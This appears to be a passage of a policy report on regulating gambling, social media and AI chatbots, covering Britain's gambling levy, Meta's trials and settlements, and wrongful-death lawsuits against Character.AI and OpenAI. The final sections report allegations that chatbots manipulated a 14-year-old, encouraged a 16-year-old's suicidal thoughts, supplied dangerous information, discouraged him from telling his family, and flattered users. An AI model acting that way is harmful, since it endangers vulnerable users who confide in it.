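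In court, the families of chatbot users may have one advantage over smokers. American cigarette packs have carried health warnings since the 1960s, which helped the companies argue that smokers knew the danger. A chatbot provider would find it harder to argue that a 14-year-old knowingly accepted the risk of delusion when even researchers cannot yet estimate that risk.

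## Gambling: a levy for treatment and duties towards customers

American states spent little of their tobacco settlement money on tobacco control. The levy that the British government introduced on gambling companies in April 2025 has stricter terms, because its revenue may pay only for treatment, prevention and research on gambling harm. British rules also oblige gambling companies to look for signs of harm among their customers and to respond when they find any.

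### Who loses money and who suffers harm

According to Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, 47% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, and the market was worth £17.5 billion in the year to March 2026, which is roughly what customers lost. Great Britain has about 55 million adults, so the average loss was nearly £700 for each recent gambler.

Some people lose far more than average. The Commission plans financial checks on online customers whose deposits exceed their withdrawals by more than £3,000 in 90 days. Over a year, that rate would come to about £12,000, or 18 times the average loss. Fewer than 3% of online accounts would reach the thresholds for a check, but Rhodes (2026), a director at the Commission, acknowledges in *Financial risk assessments update* that high spenders contribute a significant proportion of the industry's revenue. The House of Lords Liaison Committee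 adds in *Gambling Harm* (2026) that the industry makes disproportionate profits from people in deprived areas.

High spenders are also more likely to be in financial trouble. They are two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. These figures do not prove that gambling caused the debts, since some people gamble to try to pay off existing debts.

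The Lords committee puts the number of problem gamblers in Great Britain at between 1.0 and 1.5 million. The harms it lists include broken relationships, borrowing to gamble, mental illness and, in extreme cases, suicide. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* describes growing evidence of a link between gambling and suicide. This link doesn't show what share of suicides gambling causes, because debt and depression can come before heavy gambling as well as after it. The same problem arises with chatbots. Relatives suffer too, including children neglected by a parent who gambles.

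Harm seems to be less concentrated than spending. The Advisory Board cites research from the Australian state of Victoria, which estimated that 85% of gambling harm falls on people at low to moderate risk. Each of them suffers less than a severe problem gambler, but there are many more of them. The estimate depends on how researchers weigh many small harms against a few severe ones. If it is even roughly right, a treatment fund for severe cases and checks on the biggest spenders would both miss most of the harm.

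### Why people distrusted voluntary funding

Under the old system, operators had to contribute each year to an organization that dealt with gambling harm, but they could decide how much to give. Most of the money went to a charity called GambleAware. Its target was 0.1% of gross gambling yield (the amount customers stake minus the amount they win back), or about £10 million a year. In 2018-19 it received £9.6 million.

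Many companies gave little or nothing and left others to pay. Only 64% of licensed operators contributed in 2018-19. The following year, ten companies gave 63% of the money donated to GambleAware. The median donation was £250, and some companies gave £10. The target donation for an online casino with a yield of £100 million would have been £100,000.

Donors could also change their minds about who received the money. The five largest operators had promised £100 million to the Chadlington Committee. In June 2020 their trade association, the Betting and Gaming Council, announced that the money would go to GambleAware instead, and some weeks later it said the committee would get £100,000. A group of academics complained to ministers about the industry's influence. Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports that the National Health Service (NHS) cut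 its ties with GambleAware in 2022 over alleged conflicts of interest.

Charitable funding can also protect an industry's reputation. *'Playing to extinction'*, an article on gambling and suicide, cites the argument that paying for good causes gives gambling companies an "alibi". One of its examples is the Hong Kong Jockey Club, which has funded a centre for suicide prevention research since 2002.

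The voluntary system also paid for little treatment. In 2017 fewer than 3% of an estimated 340,000 high-risk problem gamblers in Great Britain received treatment, compared with about 18% of people in England with alcohol addictions. Britain's research councils had funded 540 studies related to alcohol since 2006, but only 22 on gambling. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* proposed a compulsory levy of 1%, with an independent research body to manage the research money.

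### How the statutory levy works

The government adopted a similar plan, but with different rates for different kinds of gambling. *Statutory gambling levy*, the official guidance, gives these rates as percentages of the previous year's yield (lotteries pay on a slightly different basis):

| Rate | Who pays it |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Online operators and gambling software companies |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops |
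| 0.2% | Trackside bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres |
| 0.1% | Family entertainment centres, pool betting companies, gambling machine suppliers, and charity and council lotteries |

The National Lottery is exempt from the levy. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, although NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* puts its value at roughly £100 million a year. Half (about £60 million) goes to treatment, 30% (about £36 million) to prevention and 20% (about £24 million) to research. Public bodies distribute the money. The NHS in England funds treatment, the health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) funds prevention, and a national research agency funds most of the research. The Scottish and Welsh governments receive shares for treatment and prevention.

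The treatment money comes to £40 to £60 per problem gambler, using the Lords committee's estimate of their number. That would provide £1,300 to £2,000 per patient if only 3% of them sought help, or £220 to £330 if 18% did, as with alcohol problems. The levy is therefore probably large enough to treat the few who now come forward, but may be too small if the prevention campaigns persuade many more to do so.

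The levy gives operators only a weak incentive to protect customers. If a man loses £10,000 to an online casino in a year, the casino owes £110 in levy. Persuading him to stop gambling would save the casino that £110 but lose it £10,000 in revenue. Online operators pay eleven times the rate that family entertainment centres pay, but two online casinos pay the same rate even if one looks after its customers and the other exploits them. Economic theory predicts that any levy that ignores operators' precautions will have this weakness.

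Income from the levy also depends on how much people lose. Online casinos' yield recently rose by £736 million while the whole sector's grew by £728 million, according to the trade site Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission* (2026). At 1.1%, the casinos' increase adds about £8 million a year to the levy. If customers' losses fell by 10% across the sector, the levy would raise £12 million less, even if as many people needed treatment.

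New Zealand's government first estimates what three years of services will cost, then sets levy rates on four types of gambling to recover that amount, according to the Ministry of Health's *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement Problem Gambling Levy*. If gambling falls but the need for treatment does not, the government can raise the rates.

### Disputes over the first grants

Compulsory payment stopped companies from giving only £10, but it did not end the argument about independence from the industry. In April 2026 OHID provisionally awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 voluntary organizations in England. Applicants had to promise to take no direct industry funding after April 1, according to OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026). Past industry funding did not disqualify them.

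A critic in LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that OHID had turned away newer, independent charities, while older ones with reserves built up from industry money passed its financial checks. The largest award, £4.0 million, went to GamCare, which the industry had long funded. But GamCare had also run the national helpline and a network of treatment services, so its experience may explain the award just as well as its reserves do. OHID describes its process as fair and transparent.

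Timing made the dispute worse. Charities learned of the decisions 13 days before the new funding year began, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. The government set up an emergency fund that offered up to three months of a charity's previous income. Only charities that had been using money from the old voluntary system could apply, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026), which excluded any charity that had refused industry money on principle.

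Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, did not win a grant and began charging users for a service that had been free, according to SBC News (2026). In November OHID added seven organizations, including Gamban, to its list (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). A levy can thus raise more than expected and still interrupt services if officials end the old funding before the new funding is ready.

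It is too early to tell whether the levy has improved anyone's health. NHS England took over responsibility for treatment only on April 1, 2026, a year after the levy began.

### Problem-gambling funds in American states

The United States has no federal fund for gambling treatment. State budgets for it range from about $250,000 to $20 million a year, according to Oregon Problem Gambling Services' *Oregon’s Problem Gambling Services System Report, FY2024-25*. Tupikova (2026) found in *US States Spent $145m of the $188m Set Aside for Problem Gambling* that the states together allocated $188 million in the 2025 financial year but spent only about $145 million. Britain's levy raised a similar sum for about a fifth as many people.

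Lawmakers can end such a fund, as they did in Texas. The state legislature once set aside $2 million a year for a program that treated about 760 people in its first two years. In 1996 lawmakers cut the budget by more than 80%, which left enough for a telephone hotline, and in 2004 they ended that too. The program is still in state law but has no money, according to the public radio station KTTZ (2026). The National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG) counts Texas among seven states with no dedicated public funding.

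States can also spend gambling treatment money on other addictions. In NCPG's *National Council on Problem Gambling Survey Shows Drop in Problem Gambling Risk*, the council's president, Derek Longmeier, complains that they often do. This may be sensible where one clinic treats both, but it makes it harder to tell what the money achieved.

The council supports a bill in Congress, the POINTS Act, that would direct about $100 million a year from an existing federal tax on sports betting to prevention and treatment, according to Inform USA's *Member Spotlight*. Because betting companies already pay the tax, the bill would fund care without changing their incentives.

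### What operators must watch for

British operators must monitor all their customers for signs of harm. Rhodes lists the indicators they must use: patterns of spending, time spent gambling, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account activity such as using several payment methods or changing them. An operator that sees a warning sign might stop sending the customer promotions, help them set a limit or, in serious cases, do more.

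In July 2026 the Commission decided to add financial risk assessments, which use data from credit reference agencies. It will phase them in, beginning with the largest operators. Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets out the thresholds, measured in deposits minus withdrawals:

| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Customers under 25 |
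|---|---|---|
| First stage | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The lower limits for young adults fit evidence, cited by the Advisory Board, that rates of problem gambling more than triple between the ages of 17 and 20.

Crossing a threshold triggers an automatic request to a credit agency, which tells the operator about any defaults, multiple or significant arrears, and debt management plans. The operator considers this alongside everything else it knows about the customer and decides what to do. Crossing the threshold does not itself stop the customer from gambling, and the assessment does not estimate their income or affect their credit score.

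The credit data matter because high spending alone is a poor sign of financial trouble. Suppose 4% of comparable people have defaulted on a debt in the past year, and the rate among high spenders is two to five times as high, or 8% to 20%. An operator that assumed every high spender had defaulted would then be wrong about at least four in five of them.

The thresholds will also miss people. A 30-year-old who deposits £2,900 every 90 days puts in nearly £12,000 a year without triggering a check, even if he earns £20,000. Rhodes replies that credit information is too sensitive for operators to see at lower levels of spending, and that operators must still monitor those customers in other ways.

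The Commission can fine an operator that breaks its license conditions, or take away its license. In *Financial risk assessments pilot*, Rhodes (2026) writes that the Commission's casework has found too many operators that failed to support high spenders at financial risk. Because the Commission will not discover every such case, a fine has to be well above the operator's profit to deter this. In the early stages of the new checks, however, the Commission will not penalize operators that do not act on a warning about a customer's finances, provided they meet their existing duties.

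### Whether the duties reduce harm

The Commission's pilot tested whether the checks were practical. Agencies could assess 97% of the customers above the thresholds without asking them for anything, compared with the 80% the government had predicted. But operators did not use the pilot assessments to restrict or help any customer, so the pilot cannot show whether the checks reduce debt or distress. The Betting and Gaming Council objects that the Commission has neither proved that the credit data is reliable nor published a full evaluation of the pilot, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. Rhodes accepts that the agencies' records sometimes differ, but says the errors mostly understate people's difficulties.

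The phased introduction could provide better evidence. Customers who deposit £4,900 in a day are probably much like those who deposit £5,100, but only the second group will get a check. If the second group had fewer defaults a year later, the check would be a likely reason. The comparison would fail if customers learned the threshold and stayed just below it, and researchers would learn little from it if operators ignored the warnings.

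Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask operators to refuse their business. *Self-exclusion from gambling* compares schemes in seven jurisdictions and finds that they seem to work better in Norway and Sweden, where people use electronic identification to gamble, than in Italy, Germany, Massachusetts or Victoria. Enforcement tends to be weak where governments put gambling revenue ahead of preventing harm. The comparison covers how well the schemes keep people out but doesn't show whether those people recover. People who exclude themselves have already decided to stop, so even a clear improvement afterwards could be due more to that decision than to the ban.

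Limits on the size of a bet do not depend on such a decision. In 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake on a type of betting-shop machine from £100 to £2 a spin. This slowed the fastest losses on those machines, but it did not limit how much a person could lose in a month, and a player could switch to an online casino the same evening. A loss limit that covered every operator would solve both problems, though it would also restrict customers who can afford to lose more.

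The Lords committee favors acting earlier, through a complete ban on gambling advertising. It expects the ban to shrink the industry, which would also reduce the money raised by the levy.

### Customers who move to illegal sites

Gambling companies argue that strict rules drive customers to unlicensed sites, which pay no levy and offer no protection. The Betting and Gaming Council began a campaign making this argument in December 2020, 12 days after the government announced a review of gambling law. *Regulatory Resistance?* recounts that the campaign's first press release relied on unpublished research by the consultancy PwC. PwC published a further report in February 2021.

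In early 2026, no operator was yet using financial risk assessments to decide how to treat a customer, although press coverage suggested that the assessments were already pushing people to illegal sites. Rhodes still takes seriously the general risk that checks will drive customers to those sites. Many operators now ask high spenders for bank statements, and the industry has told the Commission that some customers leave rather than hand them over. Checks that need no documents might therefore keep more people on licensed sites, as long as operators do not respond to every warning by closing the account.

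The checks could reduce total harm even if some customers moved to illegal sites. Suppose a check halves the harm to vulnerable customers who stay, while those who leave suffer twice as much harm as before. If 20% leave, total harm still falls by a fifth. It rises only if more than a third leave. A regulator therefore needs to know how many vulnerable customers move and how much worse off they are afterwards, neither of which can be worked out from an estimate of the illegal market's total size.

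### Losses in money and signs in conversation

Gambling companies can monitor customers this way because gambling leaves a financial record. An operator knows exactly how much each customer has deposited, and for someone who cannot afford it, losing the money is itself part of the harm. Lenders hold separate evidence of whether a customer is in financial difficulty. A regulator can ask for a list of everyone who deposited more than £5,000 in a day and see whether the operator checked each of them.

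A chatbot provider can infer distress only from conversations, which are easy to misread. The nearest equivalent to a credit file would be the user's medical record, and few people would let a technology company check that in the background.

Conversations can also reveal more than a betting account does. A gambler seldom tells an online casino that he is thinking of killing himself, but some ChatGPT users write explicitly about suicidal plans. A chatbot provider may learn of the danger earlier than a casino would. But to check whether the provider had recognized the danger, a regulator would have to read private conversations or trust the provider's own classification of them.

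## Social media: measured harm, trials, settlements and age limits

Social media is probably the closest precedent for chatbots. The people it harms mostly lose sleep, peace of mind and time with friends, as chatbot users may, whereas gambling companies can measure their customers' losses in pounds. Facebook opened in 2004, and juries first found its owner liable for harm to young users in March 2026, so researchers had 22 years to measure the harm before a verdict.

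### How well researchers had established the harm

Facebook reached American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used about 430,000 survey responses to compare students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

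A small average increase in symptoms can produce many more severe cases. Suppose 5% of students are ill enough to need treatment, and Facebook then worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.085 SD. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share needing treatment rises to about 5.9%, or nine more patients per 1,000 students. Facebook would have caused about 16% of all cases, too few for any patient to win a lawsuit on statistics alone.

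The result may not hold for Instagram today, because Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and hardly any students had smartphones. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm, but national averages could easily hide an effect on one age group.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,700 Americans who were willing to give up Facebook for four weeks for $102, and paid a random group of them to do so. The paid group had an extra hour a day and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group.

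Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found smaller effects in a larger experiment before the 2020 election, in which about 35,000 people gave up Facebook or Instagram for one week or six. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that the longer break improved emotional well-being by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. These effects are somewhat smaller than the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they blocked chatbots. All three experiments used adult volunteers who knew whether they were abstaining.

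Psychologists disagree about what experiments on social media use show when combined. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch replied that his average mixes very short breaks from social media, when people may suffer withdrawal, with longer ones that tend to help. For adults, the dispute is mostly about whether the average effect is small or absent. Few experiments have studied young teenagers, the group at the center of most lawsuits.

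There is better evidence that people use social media more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American adults. Letting people set limits on their own future use reduced the time they spent on tempting apps by about 16%. Paying them $2.50 for each hour they gave up reduced it by about 39%. Using a model, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

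Even willing users may wish that a platform did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much American college students would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If their fellow students stayed on the app, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if the other students left too, they would pay an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Much of an app's value to a student came from not being left out, so its popularity does not prove that it makes users better off.

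### Lawsuits about design

Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over features that the companies built themselves. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided treating Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as a publisher in its complaint. The complaint instead accused the company of deceptive and unreasonable conduct in designing its products.

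On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted a claim against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, over the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley, had used social media compulsively since early childhood and suffered from depression and anxiety. Jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

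Meta and Google both said they would appeal. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta argued teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that Google argued YouTube is a streaming platform. But a California plaintiff has to show that a company's negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not the only cause, so a jury can find for her even if family trouble also contributed.

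*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion. Even so, they might pay for only part of the harm. Punitive damages that double each award make up for uncompensated victims only if at least half of all victims win compensation. The platforms have tens of millions of young users but face only a few thousand lawsuits, which suggests that the proportion is much lower.

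New Mexico sued Meta on behalf of the public and won twice. In March a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury from May 4 to May 22, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). That trial concerned public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community.

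In August Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. Tech Policy Press reports that he ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, according to Source NM. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan compares the decision with rulings that made lead paint manufacturers and polluting factories pay for cleanup. Like a levy, the fund can pay for a teenager's therapy without proof that Instagram made that teenager ill.

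The judge also ordered changes to the product, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. According to PBS, the changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta plans to appeal.

School districts have sued social media companies over what they spend on students' mental health. A Kentucky district's case was due to be the first to go to trial, in June 2026. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with the district, and Meta followed on May 21, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). So no jury in that case has decided how much of a school's counseling budget is due to social media.

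### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, another trial against Meta opened in federal court in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought consumer protection claims, and 29 states accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The trial was likely to run through the end of October, but Meta settled on August 26 without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day (PPC Land, 2026), which made its terms enforceable in court.

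Accounts differ on how many governments signed. A clause-by-clause analysis by the digital rights group EFF (2026) lists 52, comprising every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas, plus the District of Columbia and four territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51, leaving out Guam. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings Meta's total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

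Some of the terms depend on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and payments:

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the states over ten years | $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18, Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

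Only a parent can lift these limits. The daily limit does not count video or audio that lasts 22 minutes or more, and the night-time block still allows messaging. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and pause the apps briefly after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. Teenagers can choose a feed that shows only posts from friends and accounts they follow, in chronological order.

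These rules apply only to minors, so within a year Meta must check the age of every user in the states that signed. The agreement limits how often the checks may mistake a minor for an adult. Commercial tools may do so for at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. Meta's own tools may misclassify up to 14% and 7% of these groups in the first year, then 10% and 5%. At a 10% error rate, a state with 100,000 users aged 16 and 17 could have 10,000 with adult accounts, even if none tried to cheat.

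The agreement sets no limit on how often Meta can make the opposite error of putting adults under teenagers' restrictions, though those adults can appeal. A new user who refuses the age check gets a teenager's account after 14 days. EFF objects that Meta will have to collect more information about everyone to protect some users, and that parents who link their accounts to their children's will see whom the children talk to.

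Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an outside auditor to inspect Meta's systems, data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The audits last five years, half the length of the settlement, according to the privacy group EPIC.

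Confidentiality also affects later lawsuits. Minnesota's tobacco settlement put company documents online, which may have helped smokers who sued afterwards. Users and school districts can still sue Meta, but they would have to obtain any similar evidence through their own cases. Florida and New Mexico, which did not sign, also keep their claims.

The states may spend the money on youth mental health, digital wellness, after-school and summer programs, and other remedies. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The agreement earmarks much of this for preventing or treating the harm social media does to young people, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend it. The 1998 tobacco settlement had no such earmark, and states spent most of its money on other things.

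### The size of the payment

Spread evenly over ten years, the guaranteed $12 billion is $1.2 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 net income of about $60 billion. The maximum of $17.1 billion, spread the same way, would be just under 3%.

Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram made about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. The guaranteed payment would be about 30% of that. The restrictions will also cost Meta money, because teenagers who spend less time on the apps see fewer advertisements.

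Estimates of the harm are too uncertain to show whether the sum is right. Perhaps 13 million Americans aged 13 to 17 use Instagram. If each of them, like Bursztyn's college students, would pay $10 every four weeks for everyone to stop using it, their combined loss would be about $1.7 billion a year, close to the maximum yearly payment. This leaves out costs to parents and schools, and any harm that teenagers do not recognize.

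The $567 million fund in the New Mexico judgment comes to about $270 per resident of the state. The settlement comes to at most about $59 per resident of the places that signed, of which about $41 is guaranteed. The comparison is rough, because the New Mexico case also covered sexual exploitation and an appeal court may reduce the award. Still, it suggests that Meta may have settled for much less than it would have owed if other judges had ruled as Biedscheid did.

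### Whether the settlement changes incentives

James Steyer of Common Sense Media told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta settled because "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports him, since Meta had lost twice in New Mexico and once in Los Angeles within six months. TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. Other companies now know that claims about design can reach trial and be expensive, which gives them a reason to change risky features before anyone sues.

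The settlement itself gives Meta much less financial reason to reduce harm. Meta owes the guaranteed $12 billion whether teenagers' mental health improves or gets worse. Tobacco companies' payments at least fall when they sell fewer cigarettes. If Meta found a way to make the permitted two hours more compulsive, it would keep the extra revenue and owe the states nothing more. Meta also has a reason to steer teenagers towards videos of 22 minutes or longer, which do not count towards the limit.

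Any improvement must therefore come mainly from the restrictions. Several critics told Bansal and Hendrix that they leave out important causes of harm. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, remains. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, thought the terms relied too much on parents. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the Oakland trial, wanted a requirement to show that safety measures work.

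According to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the settlement weaker than what his state won in court. The settlement's limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is lower than New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, but parents can lift it and long videos do not count towards it.

More unusually, Meta will pay up to another $5.1 billion if the states bind its competitors to similar terms. The company has a commercial reason to want this, because a teenager whom Instagram shuts out after two hours can otherwise open TikTok. Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is also a fair public health argument, since two hours on Instagram followed by three on TikTok may be no better for a teenager than five on Instagram.

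Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok went further by promising Alabama $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Alabama now gains if other states accept TikTok's terms, even if those terms don't suit them. The tobacco settlement also relied on states to impose similar charges on companies that hadn't joined it, but state legislatures did so by passing laws.

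Settlements can also let officials influence speech in ways that legislation might not. Meta agreed to keep its existing limits on what teenagers see, and the states can now enforce them. EFF notes that Meta has used one of these rules to remove information about abortion medication. EFF fears that an attorney general could press Meta to hide posts about sexual health, and that Meta has given up the free-speech defenses it could have raised against a law. A similar agreement with a chatbot provider could affect what a 16-year-old can ask about contraception.

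Researchers may be able to measure what the restrictions achieve. If Meta applies them only where it has to, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep or depression in Georgia with changes in neighboring Florida, which did not sign. Florida's own law on children's accounts would complicate the comparison, and a nationwide rollout would make it impossible.

### Australia's minimum age

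Australia restricted children's access to social media instead of charging platforms for harm. Since December 10, 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch YouTube videos without logging in.

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so the total must include many spare or abandoned accounts. It is evidence that companies acted quickly, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because a 14-year-old can open a new account with a false age or use an older brother's.

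The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, planned a better test, which follows more than 4,000 young people and their parents over at least two years. The ban began nationwide on one day, so the researchers can't compare states with and without it. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but a 16-year-old whose younger friends have left the platform is affected too.

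An age limit could help teenagers in a way that quitting on their own does not, because their friends would have to leave too. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, American students valued quitting TikTok on their own as a loss of $59 and quitting together with everyone else as a gain of $28. If the value rises steadily with the share of friends who leave, a student breaks even when about 68% of them do, which gives a rough idea of how well a ban would have to work. Australian children may feel differently, but a ban that many of their friends evade could leave those who obey it worse off.

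A ban also applies to every child under 16, including those who use a platform mainly to talk to relatives abroad. A charge on harmful features would let those children keep their accounts, but regulators would have to identify the features and measure the harm. A ban avoids that work and is easier to justify if most children under 16 would be better off without the product.

That condition would be harder to meet for chatbots. A teenager who gives up a chatbot does not lose touch with friends who keep using it, so there is less need to make everyone leave together. Many teenagers also use the same general assistant for homework and company, and banning accounts would take away both.

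## Lawsuits against chatbot providers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI for wrongful death over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. By December 2026, dozens of families, injured users and state governments had sued chatbot providers, most often OpenAI. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict, so the evidence about which harms liability covers comes from early rulings, settlements and allegations.

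### Whether a chatbot is a product and its replies are speech

Garcia alleged that Character.AI's app manipulated her son with characters that posed as real people, including one he fell in love with. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The companies asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

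On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed. She first had to decide whether product liability law applied. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness.

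Under Conway's ruling, a plaintiff can bring a product claim over defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters express. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this division illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strongest for sycophancy. A judge can see that an age check is missing without reading any messages, but has to read the chatbot's words to find flattery. However, Kirk and colleagues made a language model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal calculations, whatever the topic of conversation. If a provider can adjust warmth this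 way, warmth looks more like a design setting than an opinion.

The companies' other main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they argued that American courts have long dismissed claims that a film, game or song led a young person to suicide or violence, and that users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway accepted that the companies could invoke their users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that a language model's output is speech.

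Goldman thinks the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* was plainly wrong not to treat the chatbot's output as speech, since speech consists of words strung together. The civil liberties group FIRE calls her analysis cursory. They may well be right that the output is speech, but that would not settle the case, because courts hold doctors liable for careless advice even though it is also speech. A higher court would have to decide whether a chatbot that talks to one troubled boy every night is more like a doctor or a novel.

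Conway also let the claim against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a language model liable for what others build with it, and that they would then stop supplying outside developers. On Shavell's analysis, that liability would also give large suppliers a reason to turn away reckless customers.

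No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling, so it remains one trial judge's opinion, which other courts need not follow. The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available, and without them other families cannot tell what their own claims might be worth.

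### Raine and the California cases

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it two months later. He died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged those thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from telling his family.

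The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged their son's messages, that nobody acted on the warnings, and that the company had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations. The Raines have the conversations themselves, and OpenAI has records of what its system detected, whereas smokers' families had no comparable record of what a particular cigarette did.

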